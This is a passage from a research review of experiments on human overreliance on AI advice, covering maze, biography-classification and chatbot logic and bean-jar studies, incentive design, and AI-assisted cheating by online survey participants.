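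### Overreliance at zero

Study 3 tested how far overreliance could fall. The researchers recruited 31 more people for the hard mazes. The highlighted path stopped where it hit a wall for 16 of them, and continued past the wall in blue for the other 15. The second group accepted no wrong suggestions.

According to the paper, each person saw three wrong suggestions, so the zero is based on 45 decisions. Even if all 45 were independent, a true rate of up to 6 percent could plausibly produce that result. The zero also makes the coefficients implausibly large. The estimated difference between the blue group and people with no explanation is 41.7, with an interval from 5 to 154. This is a difference in log-odds, not percentage points. Log-odds grow without limit in magnitude as a probability approaches zero, so the estimate shows only that the difference was large.

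The blue path also gave participants information that no real system could give. If software can detect that its path crosses a wall, it can reject the path and look for another. Study 3 usefully shows that people do not knowingly accept a wrong answer in this task, but it does not give designers a feature they could build.

Rejecting a wrong exit is also easier than finding the right one. Fok and Weld point out that an illegal path does not prove that no legal path exists, and in the four-exit version a participant who rejects the suggestion still has a 50 by 50 maze to solve. If they guess among the other three exits instead, they would get two-thirds of those mazes wrong, even though their overreliance would be zero.

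### One cent or fifty cents

In Study 4, 114 people did hard mazes for a bonus on each correct answer. Everyone's bonus was $0.01 in one half of the session and $0.50 in the other, in random order. Half of the participants saw highlighted paths and the other half saw only suggestions.

The researchers added one wrong suggestion to the 15 hard mazes so that each half would have the same number, which makes 4 wrong suggestions in 16. Someone who accepts every suggestion therefore loses a quarter of the available bonus:

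at 1 cent: 4/16 × $0.01 = $0.0025 per maze

at 50 cents: 4/16 × $0.50 = $0.125 per maze

These amounts are the most that checking could be worth, since they assume it always leads to the right exit. The base payment of $4 for 20 minutes is $12 an hour. At that rate, a quarter of a cent pays for less than one second of checking, and 12.5 cents for about 38 seconds. Over eight mazes, accepting all the advice costs 2 cents in the low-bonus half and $1, a quarter of the base payment, in the high-bonus half.

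People overrelied less when the bonus was higher. The odds of accepting a wrong suggestion were about 2.5 times as high at 1 cent as at 50 cents (a difference in log-odds of 0.93, with an interval from 0.41 to 1.46). Highlighting paths, which made the errors easier to see, had a much larger effect. The odds were nearly 12 times as high without the highlighting.

Money cannot have been the participants' only motive. At 1 cent, almost any checking was a poor use of time, and in the first three studies checking earned nothing. Yet people with highlighted paths still rejected most wrong suggestions. Some said they enjoyed the puzzles. Others may have wanted to do the job properly, or worried that the researchers would reject careless work. In *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, Vasconcelos describes the bonus as a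 stand-in for such motives. The maze studies do not show how much of each motive a given amount of money replaces.

Bonuses also work less well in other tasks. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters without AI help were right 67.3 percent of the time with no accuracy bonus and 68.9 percent with one, a difference that could be due to chance. Raters with AI help did slightly worse with the bonus, but that difference could also be due to chance. One likely reason is that anyone who keeps tracing a maze will eventually find the exit, whereas more effort doesn't always lead to a correct answer in other tasks.

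How people use advice also depends on what the experimenter pays for. Holstein and colleagues had 180 people classify distorted photographs, each time either accepting the AI's label or choosing their own. One group earned 6 pence for each correct answer. Another earned 3 pence, plus 3 more if they had chosen to answer themselves. This bonus reduced the share of labels that people accepted without trying from 51 to 13 percent, but accuracy also fell, from 64.3 to 63.2 percent. People stopped accepting the AI's label even on pictures it classified better than they did, and 45 percent of the time they chose to answer themselves and then gave the AI's label anyway. Some of those answers were honest agreement, but participants also admitted to doing this for the bonus. The maze bonus avoided this problem because it rewarded the right exit, however a person found it.

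A third version worked better. It paid 6 pence extra for answering independently, but only on pictures where the AI's confidence was low. Accuracy rose to 65.3 percent. On pictures where people were better than the AI, accuracy rose from 49.9 to 57.3 percent. The equation predicts this pattern, since extra effort is worth paying for only where it is likely to improve the answer.

### Putting a price on an explanation

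If people weigh effort against reward, they should be willing to give up money for an explanation that saves them work. Study 5 measured how much, using a procedure called cognitive effort discounting. Westbrook, Kester and Braver (2013) developed it in *What Is the Subjective Cost of Cognitive Effort?*, using a memory test in which people watch a stream of letters and report when one matches the letter a certain number of places back. Participants could repeat a hard version for $2 or the easiest version for less. After each choice, the offer for the easy version rose or fell by half as much as the time before, until the two options seemed equally attractive. On average, young adults would give up $1.02 of the $2 to compare letters one place back instead of four, and older adults $1.60.

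In the maze version, 76 people chose between a maze with only the AI's suggestion, for 100 credits, and a maze with a suggestion and an explanation, for fewer credits (50 in the first offer). The paper sometimes describes the 100-credit option as doing the maze alone, but its diagram of the choice shows a suggestion in both options, so the difference in credits is the price of the explanation.

A participant who would give up 30 credits for a highlighted path accepts any offer above 70. If the steps halve each time, as in the original procedure, this participant's five choices are as follows.

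| Choice | Credits offered with explanation | Participant takes | Next offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 100 credits, no explanation | 75 |
| 2 | 75 | Explanation | 62.5 |
| 3 | 62.5 | 100 credits, no explanation | 68.75 |
| 4 | 68.75 | 100 credits, no explanation | 71.9 |
| 5 | 71.9 | Explanation | 70.3 |

The explanation is worth 100 − 70.3 = 29.7 credits to this person, which is close to the true value of 30.

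The rule printed in the 2023 paper differs from the halving procedure. If the participant declines the explanation, the next offer is halfway between the current offer and 100. If they take it, the next offer is halfway between the current offer and the previous one, which counts as zero at the start. Someone who takes the explanation at 50 will next see 25. If they take it again, the offer rises to (25 + 50) / 2 = 37.5, although according to the text it should fall. The participant in the table would end at 76.6 and seem to value the explanation at 23.4 credits. Someone who would take the explanation at any price would end at 32.8, for a value of 67.2, compared with 98.4 under the halving procedure.

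The equation may be a misprint. If the software followed it, people who valued explanations more would probably still have received higher scores in most cases, but the scores would not be true prices.

The averages reported in the workshop paper fit the framework. People gave up about 25 credits for a highlighted path and 7 for written directions. For a highlighted path, they gave up about 27 credits in a medium maze and 10 in an easy one. That was only about 2.7 cents in a medium maze and half a cent in an easy one, since 100 credits were worth 10 cents and 5 cents respectively.

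Those prices may reflect more than the value of saving effort. Westbrook and colleagues told participants that pay depended on maintaining effort, not on performance, while the maze participants earned bonuses for correct answers. An explanation could therefore be worth buying because it made a bonus more likely. For someone who expected to be right 80 percent of the time without an explanation and 95 percent with one, 84 credits with the explanation would have about the same expected value as 100 without it, before counting any saved effort.

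Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude from the five studies that overreliance is at least partly a strategic choice. The evidence shows that people respond to effort and reward in the expected directions, but not that they estimate either accurately. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) reports that people misjudge both how much time AI saves them on simple tasks and how hard those tasks would be without it. In *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026), AI help always reduced effort and made the work feel faster, but it did not always save time. The maze participants in the first four studies knew better than most AI users how much work the AI was sparing them, because they had just done similar mazes alone.

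The framework is also flexible enough to explain many results after the fact. When Buçinca and colleagues reduced overreliance by making people wait or answer first, Vasconcelos and colleagues suggested that these measures had made relying on the AI more costly. That may be right, but almost any successful intervention could be described as a change in costs or benefits. The framework can be properly tested only when researchers measure the costs separately, as Study 5 tried to do. However, Vasconcelos and colleagues did not check whether the people who paid most for explanations also overrelied least when they had them.

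### When the answer is less certain than an exit

Vasconcelos and colleagues list several reasons why people might behave differently outside the maze task. The stakes were low, and participants could gain money but not lose it. Prospect theory, a standard account of choice under risk, holds that losses weigh more heavily than equal gains (the paper states this the wrong way round). Professionals who stand to lose something might therefore check more than people offered a bonus of the same size. But checking can also be harder for professionals. The researchers cite clinicians who had no time to read explanations for individual patients and asked instead for evidence that the tool had been clinically validated.

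Participants enjoyed solving the puzzles, which probably made overreliance rarer than it would be in dull work. In pilot studies, the results also changed with small details of the screen, such as whether it showed a progress bar, the AI's name or its accuracy. The researchers chose the most neutral settings they could, but companies do not do this for commercial products, so the percentages from Study 1 should not be used as estimates for any real system.

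The explanations were perfect, unlike real ones. They traced the AI's path step by step, and every wrong path visibly ran into a wall. Vasconcelos told Stanford HAI that developers have few techniques for producing explanations that are much easier to check than the task is to do, and added, "Maybe we need to build some."

Every maze has one right exit, which may take a long time to reach, but a person who has traced a path to it knows they have found it. Many other decisions are hard because several answers remain plausible however long a person works. An explanation of such a decision cannot expose an error as plainly as a maze explanation that draws a path through a wall. An experiment in which people guessed professions from short biographies found a relation between difficulty and the value of explanations opposite to the one found with mazes.

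## Guessing professions from biographies: ambiguous decisions

Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024), in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, used biographies to study ambiguity difficulty, where several answers look plausible. They compare it to reading medical images, where the diagnosis is clearer in some cases than in others even though the images are equally complex. Similarly, a short biography takes about as long to read whether the person's profession is obvious or unclear, whereas a larger maze takes longer to solve.

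Their 200 participants read short biographies taken from the internet and chose each person's profession from five options: teacher, professor, physician, surgeon and psychologist. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, had used the same five professions and expected lay people to contribute more to this task than to predicting whether a defendant will reoffend. But on biographies similar to the AI's training data, people working with the AI in that study were less accurate than the AI alone, so its advice was useful.

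The AI in the 2024 experiment was a real classifier that predicted professions from the words in a biography and was right on 89 percent of test cases. Participants saw its prediction above the biography. For 97 of them, highlights also marked the words that counted most for and against the prediction. The other 103 saw no explanation.

### From 30 biographies to 14

As with the yes-or-no questions about meals, people can give the same wrong answer as the AI without relying on its advice. Zhang and colleagues therefore looked for biographies on which the AI was wrong but people working alone did not make the same mistake.

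The researchers first picked 30 biographies that the classifier had got wrong, one for each combination of profession, gender and difficulty (which they judged to be easy, medium or hard). Twelve volunteers then chose a profession for all 30 without seeing the AI's predictions. The researchers dropped the 11 biographies for which the volunteers' most common answer was the AI's wrong one, and kept 14 of the other 19, covering a wide range of difficulty. Participants therefore saw real mistakes by the classifier, but only ones the researchers had selected.

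Each participant judged nine of the 14 biographies without AI. They then judged the other five with the AI's wrong advice, mixed with 14 other biographies on which the AI was right, so its accuracy in this part was 14/19, or 73.7 percent. The researchers drew a new random split for every participant, so about 129 people judged each biography without advice and about 71 others judged it with advice. This provides a baseline without making anyone commit to an answer before seeing the advice, but it can't show whether a particular person changed their mind.

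The design also doesn't measure how much the participants needed help. They worked alone only on biographies that the AI had got wrong, so nobody knows how many of the other 14 biographies they would have got right without it.

### Disagreement as a measure of difficulty

Zhang and colleagues had planned to ask participants how hard each decision was, but the ratings drifted in testing. Someone might give the first three biographies the lowest difficulty rating, then come across easier ones and wish they had rated the first three higher. The question also distracted people from the decisions.

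They measured disagreement instead. *How Accurate Does It Feel?* (Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues, 2023) had also used disagreement to sort sentences about laptops and jackets into easy, difficult and impossible ones. People in that study judged three made-up classifiers, each right 73 percent of the time. They thought the classifier that erred on easy sentences was the least accurate and the one that erred on impossible sentences was the most accurate.

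The difficulty score for a biography is

d = 1 − (a − 0.2) / 0.8

where a is the share of people who chose the most popular answer without AI. With five options, a cannot fall below 0.2, so d runs from 0, when everyone agrees, to 1, when the answers divide evenly. If 60 percent of people choose the most popular answer,

d = 1 − (0.6 − 0.2) / 0.8 = 0.5

The score d does not depend on which answer is correct. If 95 percent of people call a surgeon a physician, d is about 0.06, so the item counts as very easy even though nearly everyone gets it wrong. This suits the experiment's purpose, because people who are confident in a wrong answer don't find the decision hard.

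The score also does not reflect how the less popular answers divide. It is 0.625 both when people split evenly between two professions and when half choose one profession and the rest scatter over the other four. *Using Imperfect AI to Support High-Stakes Decisions* (Zhang, 2025), a doctoral thesis, adds that a single score per item does not capture differences between people, who may not all find the same item hard.

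According to the paper's list of items, the 14 scores ranged from 0.055 to 0.611. The easiest biography described a woman with a degree in elementary education who had begun her career at an elementary school. The AI predicted "professor". The hardest described the founder of a centre that helps children with learning difficulties, partly through movement. The AI predicted "psychologist", but the dataset's correct answer was "teacher".

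The official answer is doubtful for some of the hard biographies. One woman had a doctorate in organizational behavior and had been a professor of public policy at Harvard for ten years. The AI predicted "professor", but her label in the dataset is "psychologist", so anyone who agreed with the AI counted as overrelying on it.

### Wrong advice on easy and hard biographies

The researchers grouped the biographies into easy (d below 0.25), medium (0.25 to 0.5) and hard (above 0.5). The percentages below are converted from the log-odds in their statistical models.

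| | Without AI | Wrong advice | Wrong advice with highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chose the AI's wrong answer** | | | |
| Easy (3 biographies) | 4% | 21% | 13% |
| Medium (8 biographies) | 26% | 48% | 43% |
| Hard (3 biographies) | 51% | 74% | 77% |
| **Chose the correct answer** | | | |
| Easy | 93% | 78% | 86% |
| Medium | 57% | 43% | 49% |
| Hard | 34% | 18% | 20% |

Agreement with wrong advice rose steeply with difficulty. Wrong advice lowered accuracy even on the easy biographies, where the researchers had expected little effect because people could decide for themselves. Without highlights, correct answers fell from 93 to 78 percent, and nearly all the mistakes matched the AI's answer.

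The first column makes the steep rise harder to interpret, because people who saw no AI also chose its wrong answer far more often on hard biographies. Half of their answers to those biographies matched the AI's mistake, and only a third were correct. So on at least two of the three hard biographies, the AI's mistake was almost certainly the most common answer among people working alone. The researchers had used the 12 volunteers to remove such items, but the volunteers were too few, or too different from the participants, to catch them all.

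A fairer measure leaves out the people who would have made the AI's mistake anyway. Assuming that nobody abandons an answer because the AI agrees with it, the share of the others who were misled is

(agreement with advice − agreement without AI) / (1 − agreement without AI)

easy: (0.209 − 0.040) / 0.960 = 0.18

hard: (0.737 − 0.515) / 0.485 = 0.46

By this estimate, overreliance still rises with difficulty, but by a factor of about 2.6 instead of the 3.5 that the raw agreement rates give.

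Highlights lowered agreement with wrong advice on easy biographies and not on hard ones, whereas in the maze experiments highlighted paths had helped with the hardest mazes. The effect of the highlights changed significantly with difficulty (p = .039), meaning that chance alone would produce a change this large about 4 percent of the time. In the fitted model, the log-odds of accepting wrong advice were higher without highlights by

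1.10 − 2.22 × d

At a difficulty of 0.1 the difference is 0.88, so the odds of accepting wrong advice were about 2.4 times as high without highlights. The difference disappears at a difficulty of about 0.5. Above that, highlights seem to raise the odds slightly, but only the three hard biographies lie in that range.

This is fairly weak evidence. The researchers found no significant difference between people with and without highlights when they analyzed easy, medium and hard biographies separately (p = .141, .21 and .585). The matching test for accuracy, of whether the benefit of highlights shrank as difficulty rose, was also not significant (p = .118). The researchers' model allowed for differences between participants but not between biographies with the same score. With only 14 biographies, one or two unusual ones could have produced the pattern.

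Zhang and colleagues explain the result by arguing that people can use highlights to check the AI only when they already know the answer. This is plausible, but they thought of it after seeing the data. They had expected highlights to have no effect on easy decisions and to increase overreliance on hard ones.

They also suspect that the advice influenced people unconsciously. In an optional survey afterwards, participants' ratings of how much they had thought about the AI's prediction hardly varied with difficulty or highlights. But only 91 of the 200 answered, and they may not have remembered their reasoning.

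A smaller experiment supports the link between difficulty and overreliance, using a measure of difficulty specific to each person. Zhang, Ketenci Argin and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Effect of Mental Workload and Explanations on Appropriate AI Reliance*, analysed data from 34 people who identified objects in distorted photographs, first alone and then with an AI's advice. They recorded electrical activity in each person's brain to estimate which images demanded more mental work. On those images, the odds of resisting wrong advice were about a tenth of those on less demanding images. Showing people heatmaps of the image areas that had influenced the AI made no significant difference for either kind of image.

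The size of that drop partly depends on how the researchers counted overreliance. They also included cases where someone switched from one wrong answer to a different wrong answer from the AI. Only people whose first answer was wrong could do this, and they were more common on the difficult images.

### A penny for each correct answer

Participants in the biography experiment received £2 plus £0.01 for each correct answer. In the part with AI advice, accepting every suggestion would earn a bonus of 14 pence, and answering everything correctly would earn 19 pence. The AI's five mistakes could therefore cost a participant at most 5 pence, or 0.26 pence per biography. At the average pay of £8.06 an hour, a participant would earn that amount in just over one second.

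The equation Holstein and colleagues derived for accepting advice leads to a similar conclusion. Suppose someone would be right 90 percent of the time and would pay half a penny to avoid the effort of judging a biography. If a correct answer earns 1 penny and a wrong answer loses nothing, the threshold for accepting advice is 0.90 − 0.5/1 = 0.40, so this person does best to accept the AI's answer even if it is right only 40 percent of the time.

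Participants didn't know the AI's accuracy and received no feedback, so they couldn't see how much its mistakes cost them. As in the maze experiments, many still rejected wrong advice when they had almost no financial reason to. On easy biographies they had done well without AI for the same bonus, so a general lack of effort doesn't explain their mistakes. More likely, a penny gave some of them too little reason to keep reading once an answer was on the screen.

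A larger bonus might prevent some of those mistakes. It would probably do less for hard biographies, because a second reading can't settle whether the founder of the children's centre is a teacher or a psychologist. Earlier research on crowd workers, which Holstein and colleagues review, found that paying for performance improves work only on tasks where extra effort helps. The biography experiment can't test this because everyone had the same bonus.

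Researchers seldom explain how they choose such amounts. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 studies of crowd workers making decisions with AI. Of these, 52 mentioned a bonus, usually without explaining its size, and only 12 discussed how pay might have affected the results. One of the studies paid £0.50 for each correct answer, 50 times as much as the biography experiment.

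### Do long experiments cause overreliance?

The researchers kept only 14 of the AI's mistakes, partly to keep the experiment short, because an earlier study by the same group had suggested that overreliance may increase as an experiment goes on. Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?* that participants in this field's studies often make 20 to 50 decisions in a row. People may stop thinking carefully after a while, and many real users of AI don't make so many decisions in a row.

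The 47 participants each judged 50 biographies, in ten blocks of five. Every block contained one wrong prediction, so the researchers could track overreliance across the series. They randomized the block order so that later blocks would not be systematically harder. Some participants did all ten blocks in one session. Others received a link to each new block by WhatsApp, at least an hour after finishing the previous one. Within each arrangement, some participants saw highlighted words and others did not.

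In three of the four groups, overreliance rose by about 1.5 percentage points per block, or 13 points from the first block to the tenth. In the single session, the time people spent on a biography fell from about 25 seconds to 11. Splitting the task into shorter sessions stopped the rise only for people without highlights, whose overreliance fell slightly, so long sessions don't fully explain it. People with short sessions also overrelied more on average, although a comparison of individual participants found no significant difference (p = .208).

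The short sessions may not have been restful, since participants complained about how many there were. In the thesis, Zhang suggests that people may simply rely more on an AI as they become familiar with it. If so, greater reliance during a long experiment would reflect a real tendency rather than an effect of the experiment's length. With about 12 people in each group, the study was too small to settle the question.

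Because the 2024 experiment was shortened, each participant saw only five pieces of wrong advice, about one of them on an easy biography. The finding that highlights help with easy decisions therefore depends heavily on about 214 answers to three biographies, split between participants who saw highlights and those who did not.

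## Logic questions and jars of beans: advice from a chatbot

In the maze and biography tasks, the advice was a single answer, sometimes with highlights. A chatbot's advice also includes an argument, which can sound convincing even when the answer is wrong. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, studied this kind of advice with 400 online workers, who answered logic questions and estimated how many beans were in a jar. They tested whether three changes to the advice would help people follow it only when they should.

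### Questions that anyone can reason about

Bo and colleagues needed a task that people could do without special knowledge, that took real mental effort, and that was hard to cheat on with outside help such as a search engine. They rejected factual questions because someone who doesn't know a fact can't work it out, and so has little basis for judging a chatbot's argument.

The first task used two logical reasoning questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), the American law school entrance exam. Both were labelled "difficult" and had five answer options. In one, cyclists who always wear helmets, even where the law doesn't require it, have fewer collisions than those who wear them only on the road. Yet making helmets mandatory everywhere does not reduce collisions. Participants had to choose the statement that resolves this discrepancy. The correct answer was that only very careful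 riders wear helmets voluntarily.

The second task used photographs of two glass jars, one holding 403 chickpeas and the other 856 jellybeans. Bo and colleagues took the pictures themselves, so nobody could look up the answer.

Participants read fixed advice that the researchers had prepared with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rather than chatting with the AI. Each logic question had one argument for the right option and one for a wrong option, and each participant saw one of the two at random. The wrong arguments were plausible. One question asked what would strengthen the case that a supernova had left no neutron star behind. The right answer was that the same instruments have found neutron stars much farther away. The wrong advice supported the option that scientists had watched this supernova as it happened, on the grounds that such a good view made the missing neutron star more significant.

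### When wrong advice is better than the first guess

In the jar task, an estimate can be wrong and still improve on the participant's first guess. Bo and colleagues therefore prepared five levels of advice for each jar, from very low to very high. Whether each level was good advice depended on that first guess.

One of the prepared answers put the number of chickpeas at 544, which is 141 too many. The table shows what happens to three hypothetical participants who adopt this figure or move halfway towards it.

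| First guess | Error of first guess | Error after adopting 544 | Error after moving halfway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 203 | 141 | 31 |
| 350 | 53 | 141 | 44 |
| 390 | 13 | 141 | 64 |

The first participant should follow the advice and the third should ignore it. The second would do worse by adopting it fully but slightly better by moving halfway toward it, because the true number lies between the guess and the advice. Classifying advice only as good or bad misses cases like the second.

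Participants could check some of the chatbot's reasoning. For example, they could notice that it divided the jar's volume by the volume of a chickpea without allowing for the air between chickpeas. But they could not check the size of the jar, which the chatbot had assumed. Another prepared answer for the same jar used a slightly larger size and gave an estimate of 887 chickpeas.

### Two answers and two bonuses

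Each participant answered two questions of each kind, first alone and then with the advice. Bo and colleagues paid $1.28 for about ten minutes' work, plus a bonus of up to $0.26, or about 20 percent, for correct answers. An estimate counted as correct if it was within 10 percent of the true number. Both the first and second answers to a question could earn a bonus, so each of the eight correct answers possible was worth 3.25 cents if the bonuses were equal.

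On the logic questions, accuracy rose from 36.0 percent alone to 46.1 percent with advice. If participants had chosen the correct answer whenever either they or the chatbot had it, accuracy would have been 62.1 percent. Those extra 16 percentage points would have earned them about half a cent more per question, as much as they made in just over two seconds at the basic rate of pay. As in the biography experiment, participants had almost no financial incentive to judge the advice carefully.

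Paying for both answers also gave participants a reason to hedge, as Bo and colleagues acknowledge. Someone torn between two options could choose one first and the other second, and be sure of one bonus. If the second choice matched the advice, the researchers would count it as reliance. Paying for only one of the two answers, chosen at random, would remove the benefit of hedging.

Bo and colleagues write that half of the advice on logic questions was right, but their other figures imply less. First answers matched the advice on 12.9 percent of these questions, so the participant and the chatbot can't both have been right more often than that. The share of right advice was then at most

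62.1 − 36.0 + 12.9 = 39.0 percent

if all the figures cover the same answers. This affects how participants' choices look. Following every suggestion would have beaten their 46.1 percent if half of the advice was right, but not if only 39 percent was.

### A disclaimer, red highlights and a missing conclusion

A quarter of the participants saw the plain advice. Another quarter saw the same advice with a disclaimer reminding them to verify it. The third group saw red highlights on words to which the model had assigned a lower probability when generating them, with the strongest red for words below about 37 percent. The last group saw an "implicit answer", which left out the conclusion. On logic questions the chatbot gave reasons for an option without naming it, and on the jars it left out the final division.

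The table shows how often people followed advice when it would have improved their answer and when it would not. For the jars, it counts both any movement towards the advice and near-complete adoption.

| | Plain advice | Disclaimer | Highlights | Implicit answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Logic questions** | | | | |
| Followed helpful advice | 66% | 71% | 52% | 58% |
| Followed unhelpful advice | 56% | 44% | 38% | 37% |
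| **Jars, any movement** | | | | |
| Followed helpful advice | 91% | 91% | 93% | 67% |
| Followed unhelpful advice | 85% | 78% | 77% | 57% |
| **Jars, near-complete adoption** | | | | |
| Followed helpful advice | 47% | 39% | 30% | 34% |
| Followed unhelpful advice | 32% | 21% | 23% | 33% |

People were poor at telling good advice from bad. With plain advice on the logic questions, they followed right answers only 10 percentage points more often than wrong ones. (The second row includes people who switched from one wrong answer to another, so it isn't comparable with the self-reliance ratio of Schemmer and colleagues, which leaves them out.)

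On the logic questions, highlights and implicit answers reduced overreliance. They also seem to have increased underreliance, but those changes could be due to chance. On the jar task, people who had to do the last calculation themselves were much more likely to ignore the advice altogether, even when it would have helped. Some may have decided that working out the chatbot's number was not worth the effort.

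Bo and colleagues conclude that only the disclaimer improved appropriate reliance, and only on the logic questions. Their evidence is weak. They rely on the ratio between the two rates, which rose from 1.17 to 1.62 (p = .04), but they tested this ratio 12 times (three interventions, each with one measure on the logic questions and three on the jars), so one result this strong could easily arise by chance. The tests also seem to be one-sided, since the paper gives p = .5 for two rates that are both 0.80. A two-sided test would roughly double the p-value. Each task also had only two questions, so the result might not hold for others.

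The ratio can also mislead. Someone who follows 4 percent of the helpful advice and 2 percent of the unhelpful advice would have a ratio of 2.0, higher than any group's in the experiment, while ignoring almost all of the chatbot's advice.

Participants rated their confidence before and after the advice. On the logic questions, they gained more confidence when they made the wrong choice about whether to follow the chatbot than when they made the right one (p = .02). Only the disclaimer group gained less confidence after following wrong advice than after following right advice.

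The disclaimer also took little extra time. Implicit answers took much longer, and on the jars they nearly doubled the time people spent on the advice relative to their first estimate. The extra time did not reliably lead to better choices. But the experiment lasted ten minutes, and people who see the same disclaimer under every reply may learn to ignore it.

### Does a forced first answer hide overreliance?

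Bo and colleagues used two-stage answering partly to make participants care about the questions. They wanted the task to resemble a student trying a problem before checking with ChatGPT. Online workers don't care about the questions in that way, and Bo and colleagues argue that showing them the advice alongside the question can make overreliance artificially high.

Their experiment had no group that saw the advice immediately, so it could not test this. But the argument fits the equation Holstein and colleagues derived, since online workers have little to gain from solving a problem themselves. It also fits the meal experiment with delayed advice.

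There is also evidence that order matters outside decision tasks. In *First Impressions* (2026), AI summaries of product reviews influenced people most when they saw the summaries before the reviews. People who had already read the reviews often didn't revise their opinion.

But the same evidence supports the opposite objection, that requiring a first answer makes overreliance artificially low. Bo and colleagues concede that this requirement is a form of cognitive forcing, a step that makes people think before they accept advice, and that many chatbot users will skip that step. The one-stage design is more realistic for a student who pastes the problem into ChatGPT without reading it.

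A first answer may also matter because people become attached to it. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) analysed 206 cases, from 27 people, in which the person's first answer differed from the AI's. For each extra point of confidence in the first answer, on a five-point scale, the odds of switching to the AI's answer were 42 percent lower, after allowing for whether either answer was correct. Because everyone had to state a first answer, this doesn't show that stating one creates the confidence.

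Low rates of overreliance in two-stage studies are therefore hard to interpret. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answered questions with AI help and were misled in only 1.7 percent of the cases where they had started with the right answer. The teams may have been skilled and motivated, or the two-stage design may have protected them.

Two-stage results are best read as estimates of reliance among people who have already thought about a problem. They probably understate overreliance among people who ask the chatbot first. An experimenter could measure the difference by randomly assigning half of the participants to answer first. The biography experiment did not require participants to answer first, and used other people's unaided answers as the baseline. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) kept two-stage answering but added a step in which participants had to identify the features that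 the AI had highlighted. This step shows that participants read the advice, but it also makes them pay more attention to it than they otherwise might.

### When the chatbot is nearly always right

GPT-4o was one of the most advanced models available when Bo and colleagues ran their experiment, but newer models seldom get such questions wrong. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) gave eight models an official test from April 2025, too recent to be in their training data. The five largest got between 94 and 100 percent of the logical reasoning questions right, and one of them, Kimi K2 Thinking, made no mistakes on the whole test. On 633 logical reasoning questions from older tests, GPT-5 got about six wrong, an accuracy of 99.1 percent.

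Six mistakes are too few for most experiments. At that rate, a participant would have to answer more than 500 questions to see five wrong answers. There would also be little reason to look for them. Suppose a person is right 36 percent of the time and a chatbot 99 percent, with independent errors. Following the chatbot blindly gives 99 percent accuracy, and choosing perfectly between the two gives

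0.99 + 0.01 × 0.36 = 0.9936

or about 99.4 percent. The participant needs the chatbot's help badly but gains almost nothing by judging it carefully. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that this makes overreliance harder to study but no less important, because errors become more difficult to spot as a system's answers become more convincing.

One solution is to plant the errors, as Bo and colleagues did. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) planted plausible misinformation in the replies of a live chatbot, which let them control the content and position of each error. Their 77 participants ranked survival equipment, summarised an article and planned a trip, and the researchers checked how much of the misinformation ended up in the finished work. Those who overrelied most tended to copy whole sections and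 to start without reading the task carefully. Some hesitated over a false claim, asked a follow-up question and then accepted it anyway.

Planted errors make such comparisons possible, but they also make a study less like ordinary chatbot use. A chatbot that is wrong on half of the logic questions is much less reliable than the ones people now use, and it gives wrong answers to questions that a real one would get right. The results show how people respond to a convincing wrong argument, but not how often people will be misled in practice, because that also depends on how often the chatbot is wrong.

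The alternative is to search for real failures. In a promotional case study, *Stress-Testing Frontier Models with 2K+ Expert-Written LSAT Questions*, the AI company Turing describes having experts write more than 2,000 questions intended to make models like GPT-5 fail. The models' mistakes on these questions are real, but the questions are unusual, and wording that misleads a strong model may also mislead people. An experimenter would then struggle to tell whether participants relied too much on the AI or made the same mistake on their own, as with the hardest biographies.

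A third source of errors is a weaker model. The two small models in Ku's test got only 46 and 54 percent of the logical reasoning questions right, although they wrote out their reasoning in the same format as a much larger model. An experimenter could use the mistakes these models naturally make on ordinary questions. But those mistakes may be easier to spot than a stronger model's, so participants might look more careful than they would be with a leading chatbot.

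### Participants with chatbots of their own

Because a model can now answer LSAT questions almost perfectly, the questions also no longer meet Bo and colleagues' third criterion. They had protected their questions against search engines and asked participants not to use outside help, but a participant can now paste a logic question into another chatbot and get the right answer. The jars are safer because a chatbot can only estimate the contents from the photograph.

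Participants who secretly use a chatbot would make the sample look better at resisting bad advice. Suppose that honest participants follow wrong advice 56 percent of the time, while 9 percent of the sample consult an accurate chatbot before their first answer and almost never follow wrong advice. The measured rate would fall to about 51 percent, and the cheaters would appear to be the best judges of advice in the experiment.

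The 9 percent figure is realistic for Prolific, the recruitment platform Bo and colleagues used. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* analysed keystrokes from 928 people on the platform in mid-2025. Despite measures to deter them, about 9 percent submitted text they could not have typed themselves. These participants outperformed the others by up to 1.5 standard deviations.

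*A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) found a similar rate on Prolific in the summer of 2025. Xu and Malkin ran the same five-minute survey on two platforms and looked for people who copied its questions and pasted in outside text, or who admitted using AI. They suspected 8 percent of participants on Prolific and 83.7 percent on Amazon Mechanical Turk of using AI. Their method can't prove that anyone used a chatbot, and some of the Mechanical Turk workers who admitted it may have been clicking at random. But the gap is large enough that the choice of platform clearly matters.

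More people use AI occasionally than use it in any one study. Nearly a third of about 800 Prolific users surveyed said they had used a language model for some of their survey answers, according to Stanford's business school.

Researchers disagree about how often AI agents take part in studies, which they can complete without a person. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* tested 5,200 respondents from 10 platforms and detected agents in at most 1 percent of cases, except on Mechanical Turk, where the rate was 11 to 16 percent. But Prolific funded the study and built the detection tool, which nobody else can verify, according to Sean Westwood, an outside researcher quoted in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026). *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* used different tests,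 which 6 to 41 percent of participants failed, depending on the platform, compared with only 2.4 percent of people tested in person. Agents are certainly capable of taking part, since one that Westwood built passed standard checks 99.8 percent of the time, according to 404 Media's *A Researcher Made an AI That Completely Breaks the Online Surveys*.

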